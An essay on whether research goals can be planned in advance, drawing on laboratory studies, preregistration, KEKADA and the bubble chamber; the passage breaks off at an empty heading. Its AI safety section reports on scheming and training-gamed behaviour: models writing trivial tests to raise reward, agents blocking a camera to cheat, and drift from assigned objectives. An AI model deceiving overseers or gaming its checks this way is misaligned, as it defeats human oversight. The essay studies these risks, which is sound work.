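# Research Goals That Change During the Work, and Whether They Can Be Planned in Advance

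## What it means to plan research in advance

Most researchers plan their work before they start it. A grant application sets out aims and a timetable, a clinical trial has a protocol, and the head of a laboratory divides a project among students and technicians. Early results tend to upset these plans by changing what is worth doing later and sometimes what the investigators want to know. Historians, philosophers and psychologists have studied how this happens in laboratories, in mathematics and in design. Their findings bear on whether someone could divide a project beforehand into short tasks and give each to a worker who sees nothing else, or whether somebody has to stay with the project and decide what to do next as results come in. AI systems that do research have made this practical question more pressing.

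Suppose a team wants to know why trout die every August in a river. This is its research question. A research question is what an investigation is trying to find out, as the people doing it would state it at a given moment. The team suspects a pesticide that farms upstream spray in July, and it writes down ten steps. Each step has a subgoal, an intermediate result that should help answer the research question. In the early steps, the team will measure the pesticide in the river and test it on healthy trout in tanks. In the middle steps, it will trace the pesticide to a particular farm, and in the last steps, it will try out a remedy.

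In step two, silt clogs the measuring instrument, so the team starts filtering its samples. In step four, the trout in the tanks thrive at ten times the river's concentration of pesticide. This is an anomaly, a result that contradicts what the investigators expected. The team now has no reason to look for the farm, so it puts thermometers in the river instead and finds water warm enough to kill trout. Then a technician who has been measuring the dead fish points out that they are all missing the small fin that the local hatchery clips before releasing its fish. The wild trout in the same water are alive. By September the team has stopped thinking about pesticide and is asking how wild trout survive heat that kills hatchery fish.

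### Changes of method, subgoal and question

Filtering the samples was a change of method. The team still wanted the same figure for the same reason, and anyone competent with the instrument could have made the change without knowing what the figure was for.

The team changed a subgoal when it gave up the search for the farm. Its research question was still what killed the trout, but finding the farm would no longer help answer it. It mattered who was doing the work, because a contractor told only to find the farm would have followed that instruction and found it.

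The team changed its research question when it turned to the wild trout, and no result required the change. It could have stopped after reporting that warm water kills hatchery fish. Someone had to judge that the surviving fish were now more interesting to study than the ones that had died.

Whether something counts as a subgoal or a question depends on who is speaking. A fisheries agency that pays for the work may only ever have wanted to keep trout in the river, so it would see the new question as one more subgoal. The definition therefore refers to what the people doing the work would say. If all we read about a discovery is that "the goal changed", we can't tell which of these changes took place, and whoever has to choose the next step would need to do very different things in each case.

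### Fixed plans, contingent plans and re-planning

A fixed plan is a list of subgoals chosen before work starts and followed whatever happens. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 20% chance of producing something that makes the rest of the list wrong. The chance of completing all ten steps as planned is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the plan will probably fail by the end of step four. For an even chance of finishing as written, the risk at each step would have to be under 7%.

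The 20% and the independence are both assumptions. If some projects have many surprises and others none, more plans survive for the same average rate. Some evidence on how real plans fare comes from psychology, where many researchers now preregister their studies by depositing their hypotheses, sample size and analysis in a public archive before they see the data. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 such plans against the resulting articles and found that two studies had kept to the plan in every respect. Another analysis, reported in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, found 15 out of 92.

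These rates fall on either side of the 11% in the calculation only by coincidence, and most of the departures were small. In the sample that Claesen and colleagues examined, 18 studies departed from the planned analysis, 17 from the planned rules for excluding data and 11 from the planned sample size, in one case because the researchers had mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80. Nearly all of these are changes of method. Some changes are closer to the research question. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 93 plans in economics and political science in which over a third of the papers did not keep to the planned hypothesis. The counts show only that researchers seldom do exactly what they said they would, even within a single study and with the plan on public record.

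A contingent plan is more ambitious. It specifies, before work starts, the next step for each foreseen result. For the trout, the plan might be to look for the farm if the fish in the tanks die and to take the river's temperature if they live. Such a plan can quickly grow too large. The economist Benjamin Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines a paper with one main table of results and ten follow-up tables. Each follow-up can come out positive, zero or negative, and the question for each table depends on the answer in the one before. Ten steps with three possible results each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches. The planner needs one instruction for the first step, three for the second, nine for the third and so on, for a total of 29,524, of which the project will use ten.

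Some projects branch less. If the right next step depended only on the latest result, 28 instructions would cover all ten steps. Contingent planning has worked in medicine where the possible results are few and familiar. Olken mentions adaptive trials, whose design changes as the data come in, according to rules the investigators wrote beforehand. In economics, early plans that tried to cover every possibility often ran to more than 50 pages, and Olken thinks researchers who spread their attention over every possible regression tend to neglect the few that turn out to matter.

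A contingent plan has no branch for a result that nobody foresaw. This is a bigger problem than the size of the tree, which a fast enough computer might fill in. Olken gives an example from a study of scholarships in Kenya. Lightning struck a school, some people in the community connected the lightning with the organisation that ran the scholarships, and several schools withdrew. The researchers then had a good reason to analyse the remaining schools separately, but no reasonable plan would have included a branch for this. The clipped fins are the same sort of result. If each of ten steps has even a 5% chance of producing an unforeseen result, a contingent plan will cover the whole project about 60% of the time. That is much better than 11%, but the probability still falls in the same way as projects get longer.

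The remaining case is re-planning, which means choosing new subgoals, or a new question, after seeing a result. This can make chance findings look like successes, which is why researchers use preregistration. A researcher who measures 100 outcomes of a treatment that does nothing will find, on average, five that pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. If she can decide afterwards what the study was about, she can almost always report a success. The strict remedy is to treat any unexpected finding as a hint and test it in a new study, but Olken points out that social scientists rarely have the money for one. He also repeats a joke by another economist, William Easterly, about the opposite error of sticking too closely to a plan. In the joke, Columbus registers a plan to test whether sailing west reaches the Indies, bumps into America, reports no effect and loses his funding.

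### Why anyone wants short-horizon workers

Re-planning seems to require somebody who knows the whole project, but there are old reasons for preferring short-horizon workers. A short-horizon worker is a person or AI system that receives one brief task, is responsible only for that task and then leaves the project. Such workers are easy to check and replace. Another reason comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, and involves what the worker might come to want.

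Long-horizon agency means choosing present actions for their distant effects, and adjusting course to bring those effects about. A system with an aim for next year has a reason today to stop anyone from switching it off or correcting it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that tests are unlikely to expose this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They would forbid developers to build such agents. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI system might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He thinks that training on longer tasks makes aims that reach beyond the task somewhat more likely, partly because the system gets more practice in reasoning about distant effects. He admits that part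 of this is a hazy intuition he does not know how to justify.

The corresponding remedy is myopic training, which means training an AI system only on the near-term results of its actions, so that it has no reason to pursue distant ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward to favour the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. Myopic training leaves out the later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried this at Google DeepMind on a language model that first wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward rose while the quality of its code stayed low. Under myopic training, the model did not learn this trick, because easy tests raised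 its reward only at the next step, not at the step where it wrote them.

A system that looks only one step ahead needs guidance about which step is useful. In MONA, an overseer provides it by rating how much each action seems likely to help with the rest of the task, without waiting to see the outcome. Because the overseer supplies the foresight, the system will not learn strategies that the overseer cannot understand, whether harmful or excellent, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They judged the dangers from the systems of early 2025 too limited to justify losing the excellent strategies, so they did not recommend MONA for those systems. MONA is also not a guarantee, because it removes only one incentive and a system may have picked up distant aims in some other way. A stricter method, in which the system does not consider the future at all, would probably reduce ability much more,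 according to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, because so many tasks need some planning ahead.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much performance an agent loses when it is trained with a short horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) comes closest, using a toy world on a four-by-four grid where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. Ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5% of runs. Myopic training with a perfect overseer produced none, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, there was still no cheating, but intended behaviour fell to 11.9%. The short horizon doesn't explain that drop, because the agent with the perfect overseer had the same horizon and lost almost nothing. Heath, who trained for a few thousand steps at most where the original work used about a million,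 attributes the drop to too little training. However, the perfect overseer already had the right next move, which is usually uncertain in research.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about how far such workers could go. If people can recognise a good next step that they could not have thought of themselves, then an AI system that cares only about approval for its latest suggestion might help them get far towards a distant goal. He grants that the method may be less competitive than training directly on long tasks. It is also disputed whether the planner and its workers would together amount to a long-horizon agent after all.

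### A lasting record, a lasting worker and a lasting objective

A persistent re-planner is whoever stays with a project from start to finish and decides what to do next. "Persistence" is ambiguous here, because a project can keep its record, its worker or its objective without keeping the other two.

The written record consists of the notes, data, code and reports that one worker leaves for the next. Software engineers have become good at making it outlast the worker. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a log of everything an AI agent has done outside the program that runs the agent. If that program crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry. The engineers keep the full log because it is hard to tell in advance which details a later step will need. The team on the river had the same difficulty. If its form for dead fish had columns for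 date, place and length but none for fins, a newcomer could have studied every sheet and never thought of the hatchery. To preserve that clue, someone would have had to think of adding a column for fins.

In 2018 the research organisation Ought ran an experiment in which the record and the objective persisted but the workers changed. As Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles and passed on only a shared document and the code. The objective could not shift because each puzzle had one right answer, which a website would confirm. The players spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four. The organisers had expected each puzzle to take one person between 20 and 90 minutes. In the longest chain, 41 people in succession failed to remove an error in a single line of code.

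The comparison is rough because the turns were spread unevenly over the puzzles, the players were new to the format, and nobody ran a matched group of people working alone. One player's recollection is perhaps more useful than the totals. He sometimes opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent his whole turn reading. He got furthest when an earlier player had spent ten minutes planning and left a small job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

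It is no clearer how much the lasting worker contributes in AI systems. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, found no controlled comparison that separates a model's own competence over a long task from the help it gets from the memory and tools around it, and calls this the most consequential measurement still missing from its field.

A worker can drift from an objective even when its wording stays the same. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise profit for an imaginary hedge fund, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted away from its instructions over 30 rounds of trading. The newer models kept to the instructions when they played from the beginning. But when they took over GPT-4o-mini's game with its full record, several picked up the wrong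 objective from that record and continued to drift, although the original instruction was still in force. Only two, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, consistently returned to maximising profit.

Menon and colleagues could call this drift because the instructions specified which goal was right. The trout team had no such standard. It kept its workers and notes but not its objective, and someone who read the file afterwards might conclude either that the team had learned something or that it had drifted.

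## Unexpected results in four molecular biology laboratories

The trout study was invented, with its surprises timed to suit the argument. How often real projects change direction like this is harder to find out. Scientists looking back on a discovery tend to forget how their plans changed, so an observer has to be present before the results come in. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing four molecular biology laboratories at a major American university, as he describes in *How scientists think* (1997).

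Dunbar wanted laboratories where discoveries were likely. He consulted scientists, one of them a Nobel laureate, and searched the literature to find six researchers known for innovative work. All six agreed to take part, and he chose four after interviewing them about their plans for the coming year. In each laboratory he picked projects that had just started or were about to start, so that his recordings would start before any discovery. By the end of the year he had data on 19 projects.

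Dunbar spent the first four months getting to know the laboratories and looking for where new ideas came up. One of the main places was the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others question them and suggest new experiments. People at a meeting reason aloud anyway, so he could record their thinking without influencing it. He found the recordings more complete than interviews, notebooks or papers, since the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed. He also interviewed the presenter before and after each meeting. In the first interview he asked what the hypotheses were, what the data meant and what the next step would be, so that he could see how the meeting affected the plan.

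### Seventy results from one laboratory

Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker then coded four meetings of an immunology laboratory with 22 postdoctoral researchers, five graduate students and four technicians. They classified each experimental condition, meaning one treatment or comparison group within an experiment. Of 70 conditions, Dunbar counts 22 with expected results, 18 with unexpected results and 30 that were exploratory, meaning that the scientist made no prediction and ran them to see what would happen.

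Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, the master's thesis behind these figures, divides the same 70 results differently. She counts 27 as unexpected, nine more than Dunbar's chapter, and 21 as exploratory or impossible to classify. For exactly nine of her 27, the scientist had no hypothesis beforehand or the coders could not tell, and Dunbar's chapter appears to count those nine as exploratory. A scientist can be surprised without having a hypothesis, for instance when a comparison group does not behave as it usually does. If the nine are counted as exploratory, surprises made up 26% of all the results and 45% of those that somebody had tried to predict. If they are counted as unexpected, the shares are 39% and 55%.

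The group talked far more about the surprises than about the expected results. Baker counted an interaction whenever someone other than the presenter spoke, and found 176 interactions about unexpected results and 23 about expected ones. That is an average of between six and seven for each of her 27 surprises and one for each expected result. These totals are somewhat inflated because she counted an exchange about several conditions once for each condition. Most of the discussion concerned four to ten of the surprises. In a sample of her coding sheets, one condition has 64 interactions and none of the eight others has more than five.

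The presenters had noticed the unexpected results before anyone pointed them out. In the unprompted parts of their talks, they reasoned about unexpected results in 87 passages and about expected ones in 34.

### Which surprises the scientists followed up

The scientist had stated a hypothesis in advance for 18 of the surprises. Ten of these results contradicted the hypothesis. The other eight agreed with it and were surprising only in size, as when a molecule that should protect an animal from radiation protected it much better than anyone had predicted. Scientists formed new hypotheses after eight of the ten contradictions and four of the eight results that agreed, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The pattern was clearer when Baker separated the treatments under study from the control conditions that scientists run for comparison. All six treatment results that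 contradicted the hypothesis led to new hypotheses, compared with eight of the other 21 surprises. Baker warns against neglecting a strange control result, because it may mean that the whole experiment has gone wrong.

According to a later analysis, which Dunbar summarises without giving counts, the scientists' response to a surprise also depended on when it came. Early in a project, they ignored surprises that affected only an auxiliary assumption, one they had added to get the experiment to work, but paid attention to those that went against a central assumption of their field. Late in a project, they paid attention to both kinds.

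Baker also noticed that a surprising result could be left unexplored because nobody at the meeting could suggest an explanation. In another case, a researcher had a result with broad theoretical implications but did not pursue it hard, because he wanted to find a cure for a disease. A visitor who saw only that result would probably have chosen differently. The visitor might have been right about the science, but would have needed to know the project's purpose to make the same choice as the researcher.

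Most surprises did not lead scientists to change their research question. Some kept their hypothesis and tried a different method, and many adjusted the hypothesis or added detail to it, which gave them new subgoals. They abandoned a theory altogether only twice in the four meetings. Baker found that scientists rarely switched to a new line of research, which usually meant giving up work they had already put time and effort into. She thinks a switch is most likely when a result has little to do with the current hypothesis and suggests that something more basic is wrong.

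### How colleagues changed a presenter's conclusions

In another laboratory, which studied HIV, a postdoctoral researcher presented five sets of findings in a single talk and drew 11 inferences from them about how the virus works. Other members of the laboratory narrowed, widened, replaced or discarded seven of the 11. In all the reasoning that Dunbar analysed from this laboratory, more than one person contributed to 30% of the inferences.

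He also had a tape of a discovery being made in the immunology laboratory. To protect the scientists, he disguised the diseases and left some details vague. A postdoctoral researcher was studying immune cells called B-cells in hamsters. One type causes a heart disease and another a joint disease, and everyone assumed that each type was drawn to its own organ and started the disease there. The researcher found both types in both places. The director asked why, and when the researcher did not know, asked what the two types had in common that would let them into both places. The researcher then recalled a labmate's experiments, which suggested a chemical feature that both types shared. Several people built an explanation on this, found that it did not cover all the results, and tried again. They concluded that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and a separate one starts the disease.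 Others at the meeting then proposed the next experiments.

So the person who had done the experiment noticed the anomaly, the director turned it into an answerable question, and colleagues with projects of their own supplied much of the rest. This was common in the immunology laboratory. Of the 41 new hypotheses about unexpected results that Baker counted, 22 came from people other than the presenter. Re-planning therefore did not depend on one person keeping the whole project in mind. These colleagues were not short-horizon workers, though, because they had heard about one another's work week after week and used what they heard. Scientists in the four laboratories drew 31 analogies to a specific earlier finding about the same organism, and in 22 of them the finding came from their own laboratory.

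Nobody has tested how often a careful newcomer could make such a discovery from the written record alone. One week, one month, three months and nine months after the discovery, Dunbar asked the researcher how he had made it. The researcher never recalled the analogies, or that the others had reasoned it out with him. Dunbar concludes that such steps are lost unless somebody tapes them, and that many never reach the notebooks. This is a good reason to distrust histories of discovery, but a newcomer can have the next idea without knowing how the last one arose. The B-cells in the wrong organs would have been in the record. The newcomer would have had difficulty connecting them with a colleague's experiments on something else, in a laboratory of more than 30 people.

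### The claim that more than half of results are unexpected

Dunbar's work is best known for the figure of more than 50% unexpected results, which does not appear in his 1997 chapter. The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure* repeats it from a *Wired* article by the journalist Jonah Lehrer, as the share of experiments that gave unexpected results. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes a version in which more than 50% of the data was unexpected, and over 75% in some laboratories.

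The immunology meetings cannot support a general figure of this kind. Dunbar and Baker chose that laboratory because it had produced many expected and unexpected results, and they studied only two presenters, one of whom Baker included because he made an important discovery at one of his meetings. The larger figure matches a later paper by Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues (2004). *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* analysed 12 meetings in three laboratories that worked on bacteria, parasites and viruses, apparently the other three of the original four. Of the 417 results from 165 experiments, 223 (53%) were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions. The paper has no separate category for exploratory results, so this percentage is hard to compare with Baker's. The paper also pools the three laboratories because they were remarkably similar, which does not fit well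 with a figure above 75% in some of them.

After an expected result, the scientists usually went on to the next experiment they had already planned. When a result was inconsistent, they usually blamed the method first. They suspected a methodological problem, such as a wrong incubation temperature, in 196 of the 223 cases and offered a theoretical explanation in only 27. They followed up 154 of these results, and the unexpected result recurred in 84 cases, for which they gave 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones. Interviews after the meetings suggested that they had started with the method because they knew how often methods fail. Woo and Walsh (2025), who observed materials scientists for two years, likewise treat failures in producing data as routine.

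The immunologists had looked much less defensive, trying to explain the result away in only 18 of their 255 passages of reasoning about unexpected results. Part of the difference may come from the coding, since Baker counted passages of talk, while Fugelsang and colleagues classified each result by the kind of explanation it received. In both studies, repetition seems to have persuaded scientists that an anomaly was real. But a short-horizon worker may see the anomaly only once, reasonably blame the equipment and leave, and the next worker may do the same. Somebody has to compare their reports to notice that the same anomaly keeps occurring.

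### Why other studies found that people resist anomalies

Before Dunbar, psychologists had mostly concluded that people ignore evidence against their ideas. In a task by Peter Wason, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and participants try to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guess that the numbers must rise by two and try only triples that fit the guess. The actual rule is that the numbers increase, so they hear "yes" every time and never discover their mistake. Clark Chinn and William Brewer surveyed such experiments and episodes from the history of science, and listed seven responses to anomalous data. In Baker's summary, people may ignore the data, reject it for a stated reason, declare it irrelevant, put it aside for later, reinterpret it to suit the theory, change a minor part of the theory, or give the theory up.

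The scientists Baker studied rarely ignored, rejected or reinterpreted a result. She suggests that they had more options than Wason's participants, who knew nothing about the subject and had little to replace a failed guess with. Some psychologists had also used a strict standard, counting people as ignoring the evidence unless they dropped their theory at once. By that standard, Baker's scientists would also count as ignoring many of their unexpected results.

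An earlier experiment by Dunbar, which Baker describes, suggests another cause. Dunbar asked people to work out how certain genes are controlled, using a simulated laboratory, and led them to expect the wrong mechanism. When their evidence kept contradicting that mechanism, only a third found the right one. When he changed the simulation so that participants could first find evidence for the mechanism they expected, with some discrepancies left over, three quarters found the right one. Dunbar argued that people in the original version were still trying to reach the goal they had set themselves, and used the contrary evidence only to look for ways of reaching it. If he is right, giving someone a narrow subgoal can make an anomaly harder to use even when it is easy to see.

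Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that whole fields resist unexpected results. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that most research is "normal science", which fills in the details of a framework that the field takes for granted. Scientists treat a contrary result as a puzzle to solve within the framework or as somebody's error, and they may leave it unsolved for years. They lose confidence in the framework only when anomalies persist and seem to matter. Kuhn thought this resistance was useful because a scientist who examined every anomaly would get little done. He also thought that nobody would recognise an anomaly without the detailed expectations that a framework provides.

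The laboratory studies fit this view better than they first appear to. Most of the immunologists' hypotheses were recent and only partly worked out, so a surprising result usually added detail to a hypothesis rather than overturning it. The scientist most reluctant to give up a theory had a fully formed one. However, the scientists did pay attention to results that contradicted the central assumptions of their field, and in the B-cell meeting they gave up a shared assumption within an afternoon.

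Some evidence suggests that scientists pay this attention to unexpected results even without a roomful of colleagues. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers for 53 minutes as they studied images of a galaxy, and a physicist for 15 minutes as he checked a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The astronomers remarked on 27 features, a third of them anomalous, and the physicist on nine, four of them anomalous. Within the same stretch of work, the astronomers referred back to anomalies over four times as often as to expected features, and the physicist over three times as often. They also returned to some anomalies much later, after looking at other things, which they could not have done if they had stopped after the first image. Three people are far too few to establish a rate.

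### A program that follows surprises

In the 1980s, Deepak Kulkarni and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon tried to make a program, KEKADA, that would pursue surprises by rule, as good researchers might. They modelled it on Hans Krebs, the biochemist who discovered in 1932 how the liver makes urea, which mammals excrete to get rid of surplus nitrogen. The historian Frederic Holmes had reconstructed Krebs's work in detail from his notebooks and from interviews. Kulkarni and Simon explain in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* that they drew the program's strategies from such records of what scientists did. They also gave the program the biological knowledge that Krebs had when he began, as Dunbar and Klahr (2012) note in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*.

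KEKADA starts by choosing a problem from a list, such as which substances the liver turns into urea. It proposes hypotheses and then an experiment, for example adding a particular amino acid to slices of liver. Before it receives the result, it sets the range in which it expects the amount of urea to fall. The program has no laboratory, so a person supplies the result. If the amount is within the range, KEKADA adjusts its confidence in its hypotheses and carries on. If the amount is outside the range, it adds the problem of explaining the surprise to its list and gives it priority over all other problems.

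Krebs's great surprise was that the amino acid ornithine made liver slices produce far more urea from ammonia than he had expected. When KEKADA gets a surprising result like this, it tests similar substances to see how widely the effect holds, and it varies the conditions to see what the effect depends on. In this way it reaches Krebs's conclusion that ornithine helps to form urea without being used up.

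In the terms used for the trout, KEKADA changed its subgoal from surveying many substances to explaining one, but kept its research question, which was how the liver makes urea. Its list of problems, its expectations and its confidence in each hypothesis were explicit, so a fresh copy of the program could have taken over at any point and chosen the same next experiment.

Kulkarni and Simon already knew what Krebs had discovered, though, and they took their rules from his successful work. KEKADA shows that such rules are enough to reproduce his discovery, which is weaker evidence that they would lead to a new one. Baker raises a more practical problem. A program that puts every surprise first seems to assume that surprises are uncommon, but the immunologists she studied had 27 to deal with in four meetings, and each one they pursued would have produced more. They chose which to leave alone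 based on what they already knew, what the work would cost and what they ultimately wanted from the project. Someone could write rules for these choices too, but the rules would be longer and would have to include the purpose of the project.

KEKADA's rule, "find out why", improves on a contingent plan in one respect, because it applies to any result outside the expected range, including one nobody foresaw. The trout that thrived in pesticide would have triggered the rule, but the missing fins would not have, because the team had no expectation about them.

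## The bubble chamber and the revision of goals when apparatus fails

KEKADA's runs involved no broken equipment, because a person supplied the results. Experimenters, however, spend much of their time getting apparatus to work, and a failure at that stage can upset a plan as thoroughly as a surprising measurement. The sociologist Andrew Pickering built a theory of research around such failures. In *The Mangle of Practice* (Pickering, 1993), he illustrates it with the bubble chamber, which the American physicist Donald Glaser invented in 1952. Pickering relies on a history by Peter Galison for the events. Glaser also gave several accounts of his own, which do not always agree with Pickering's or with one another.

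### The search for a denser detector

In 1947 two physicists photographed a new kind of particle among the cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. These "strange particles" took far longer to break up than theory allowed. Physicists wanted many more examples, but their main instrument, the cloud chamber, produced about one interesting picture a day, as Donald Glaser recalled in a 2000 interview with Anders Bárány, *Donald A. Glaser*. A cloud chamber holds a vapour that is ready to condense. When a charged particle crosses it, droplets form along the particle's path and a camera records the track. But a gas contains so little matter that a cosmic ray seldom hits anything in it. Glaser had used cloud chambers as a student, and when he started work at the University of Michigan he set out to find a denser substance that would also show tracks.

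Glaser also had a more personal aim. In the oral history *The Bubble Chamber, Bioengineering, Business Consulting, and Neurobiology* (2006), he separates his professional wish for more data from his wish to stay out of the large teams that worked at accelerators, the machines that produce beams of fast particles. He pictured himself on a mountain, skiing while the detector ran. He told Galison that he had wanted "to save cosmic-ray physics".

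A single particle leaves too little energy to see, so a detector has to amplify its effect. In his Nobel lecture, *Elementary particles and bubble chambers*, Glaser (1960) describes listing every material he could think of that was unstable enough for a tiny disturbance to change it visibly. He tried a liquid that hardens into plastic, hoping to remove a solid copy of each particle's branching path, but the liquid slowly turned brown. He also built a chamber in which particles set off sparks between charged plates, but the sparks wore away the coating on the glass.

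Pickering calls each of these failures a resistance, which he defines as "the occurrence of a block on the path to some goal". An accommodation is whatever the researcher does to get round the block, such as changing the apparatus, the explanation or the goal itself. Whether a result is a resistance therefore depends on the researcher's goal. The brown liquid was an excellent dosimeter, a device that measures total radiation dose, but Glaser had no use for one. A short-horizon worker whose whole task was to make radiation harden the liquid could have reported the same result as a success.

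### Boiling ether and a table of waiting times

Glaser turned next to superheated liquids, which are hotter than their boiling point but have not started to boil. A liquid boils by forming bubbles, but surface tension makes small bubbles collapse. A bubble grows only if its radius is greater than 2σ/ΔP, where σ is the surface tension and ΔP is the amount by which the vapour pressure inside exceeds the pressure outside. In a clean, smooth vessel nothing starts a large enough bubble, so the liquid can be heated well above its boiling point without boiling. Glaser wondered whether a passing particle could start one. Heating a liquid lowers its surface tension and raises its vapour pressure, so in a very hot liquid even a tiny bubble would grow. For diethyl ether, which normally boils at 34.6°C, he calculated that he would need about 140°C.

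That seemed unreasonably hot to him, so he went to the library to see how far anyone had superheated ether. He found a 1924 paper by three chemists who had kept it from boiling for hours at 130°C. At 140°C it erupted at erratic intervals, and they listed 30 waiting times to show this. Glaser saw that the times followed the pattern of random, independent events with an average gap of about a minute. He then estimated how often cosmic rays and background radioactivity would have set off an eruption in the chemists' tube, and got about once a minute.

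In this case a newcomer, Glaser, found the next step in a written record more than 25 years later, apparently without meeting the chemists who had left it. He could use it because the chemists had published figures they could not explain, and because he knew how often cosmic rays pass through a small tube. Other records would have discouraged him. Nearly all the textbooks disagreed with him about the vapour pressure inside a bubble. The physicist Enrico Fermi had already thought of a bubble chamber and produced a proof that it could not work, but Glaser says the proof rested on a subtle mistake about this same pressure. Glaser was grateful that he had not known Fermi's textbook.

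Glaser's first test needed only a bent glass tube of ether and two baths of oil. When a colleague took a radioactive source out of its lead container, the ether boiled at once. He then built glass chambers that held a few cubic centimetres, with a piston to lower the pressure suddenly, and photographed lines of bubbles along the paths of single particles.

Glaser predicted the working temperature before he heated any ether, so Pickering goes too far in writing that Glaser had no way of knowing beforehand that his bubble chamber prototypes would succeed where his other detectors had failed. But Glaser's reason for trying hot ether was partly wrong. His prediction came from a theory in which electric repulsion between charged atoms opens the bubble, and physicists later replaced that theory with one in which the particle heats the liquid along its path.

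### Why the chamber would not work on cosmic rays

A bubble chamber can record particles only for a moment after the piston lowers the pressure, and nobody knows when the next interesting cosmic ray will arrive. Physicists with cloud chambers had solved this problem by using an electronic counter to trigger the expansion just after a particle passed through. Droplets then formed along the trail it had left. Glaser connected his chamber to a counter in the same way and got no tracks. He tried other triggers, including the faint sound of the ether starting to boil, and all failed.

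Glaser concluded that the trail in the liquid must disappear before the piston can move. He later showed that it lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and his calculations suggested about a hundred-millionth. This explanation gave him a reason to stop looking for a trigger, because it ruled out every trigger that expanded the chamber after the particle had passed, including those he had not tried. At an accelerator the particles arrive in bunches at known times, so an operator can expand the chamber just before each bunch. Glaser gave up on cosmic rays and took his chamber to the accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State.

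A newcomer who read that the trail vanished could probably have suggested an accelerator too. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at the accelerator laboratory in Berkeley, California, heard about the invention from Glaser over lunch in April 1953. Alvarez (1969) recalls in *Recent Developments in Particle Physics* that he was discussing a much larger chamber with a colleague that night. But the newcomer could not have decided for Glaser whether more data was worth giving up work on the mountain.

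It is also unclear how much this changed Glaser's plan. In his Nobel lecture, he said he knew from the start that large accelerators were coming and wanted a detector that could recover within a few seconds, so that it would suit them as well as cosmic rays. If so, accelerators were an option he had kept open, as in a contingent plan. In the interview with Bárány, 40 years later, he said that he had not wanted to work with accelerators and had been "trapped" into it. Both accounts are recollections, and both may be true, since he could have kept the option open while hoping not to use it.

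### Liquid xenon, and what survived the failures

The first chambers were too small to compete with other detectors at accelerators, because they put so little matter in the way of the beam. The best filling for a larger one was liquid hydrogen, because its nuclei are nearly all single protons, which makes collisions easy to interpret. But hydrogen has a low density, so the chamber would have to be big, and Michigan had no equipment for working at the low temperatures that liquid hydrogen requires. Glaser chose liquid xenon, which is much denser. He told Galison that he was looking for a last "unique niche" to fill without a large engineering staff. In the oral history Glaser also gives a scientific reason. Gamma rays leave no tracks, but xenon's heavy atoms turn them within a few centimetres into pairs of electrons, which leave visible tracks.

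The xenon chamber produced no tracks when Glaser's group first ran it. Colleagues at Los Alamos suggested adding a little ethylene, the tracks appeared, and by 1956 the group was doing experiments.

| | Around 1950 | By 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | How strange particles form and decay | The same, with other decays that give off gamma rays |
| What the detector had to provide | Many more events, as tracks in photographs | The same |
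| Source of particles | Cosmic rays, by preference | Accelerators |
| Substance in the detector | Undecided | Liquid xenon with ethylene |
| People and money | Glaser and one student, with $2,000 for the first two and a half years | Nine people and a budget of about $50,000 |

Pickering uses this history to argue that goals emerge during the work. Researchers model a new goal on something that already exists, as Glaser modelled his detector on the cloud chamber, but the model can be extended in many directions. Which direction they take, and what they want afterwards, depends on resistances that nobody can list in advance. He allows that goals change more slowly than the daily work. He also admits in a note that the line between means and ends is blurred, and counts the different triggers as means and the move to accelerators as a change of goal.

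The table supports the narrower claim that Glaser kept wanting more events after every failure and judged each new attempt by that goal. He dropped the subgoal of a cosmic-ray detector, and with it his hope of saving small-scale cosmic-ray physics. His preference for small groups lasted longer. It influenced the choice of xenon and eventually led him to leave the field. His last paper in particle physics had 23 authors, and after winning the Nobel Prize in 1960 he moved to molecular biology.

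A successor taking over the work who knew only that Glaser wanted more strange particles could have made sensible new plans after each failure, but would have had little reason to choose xenon over hydrogen. To make Glaser's choice, the successor would also have needed to know what Michigan lacked and how Glaser liked to work.

### How Alvarez divided the work

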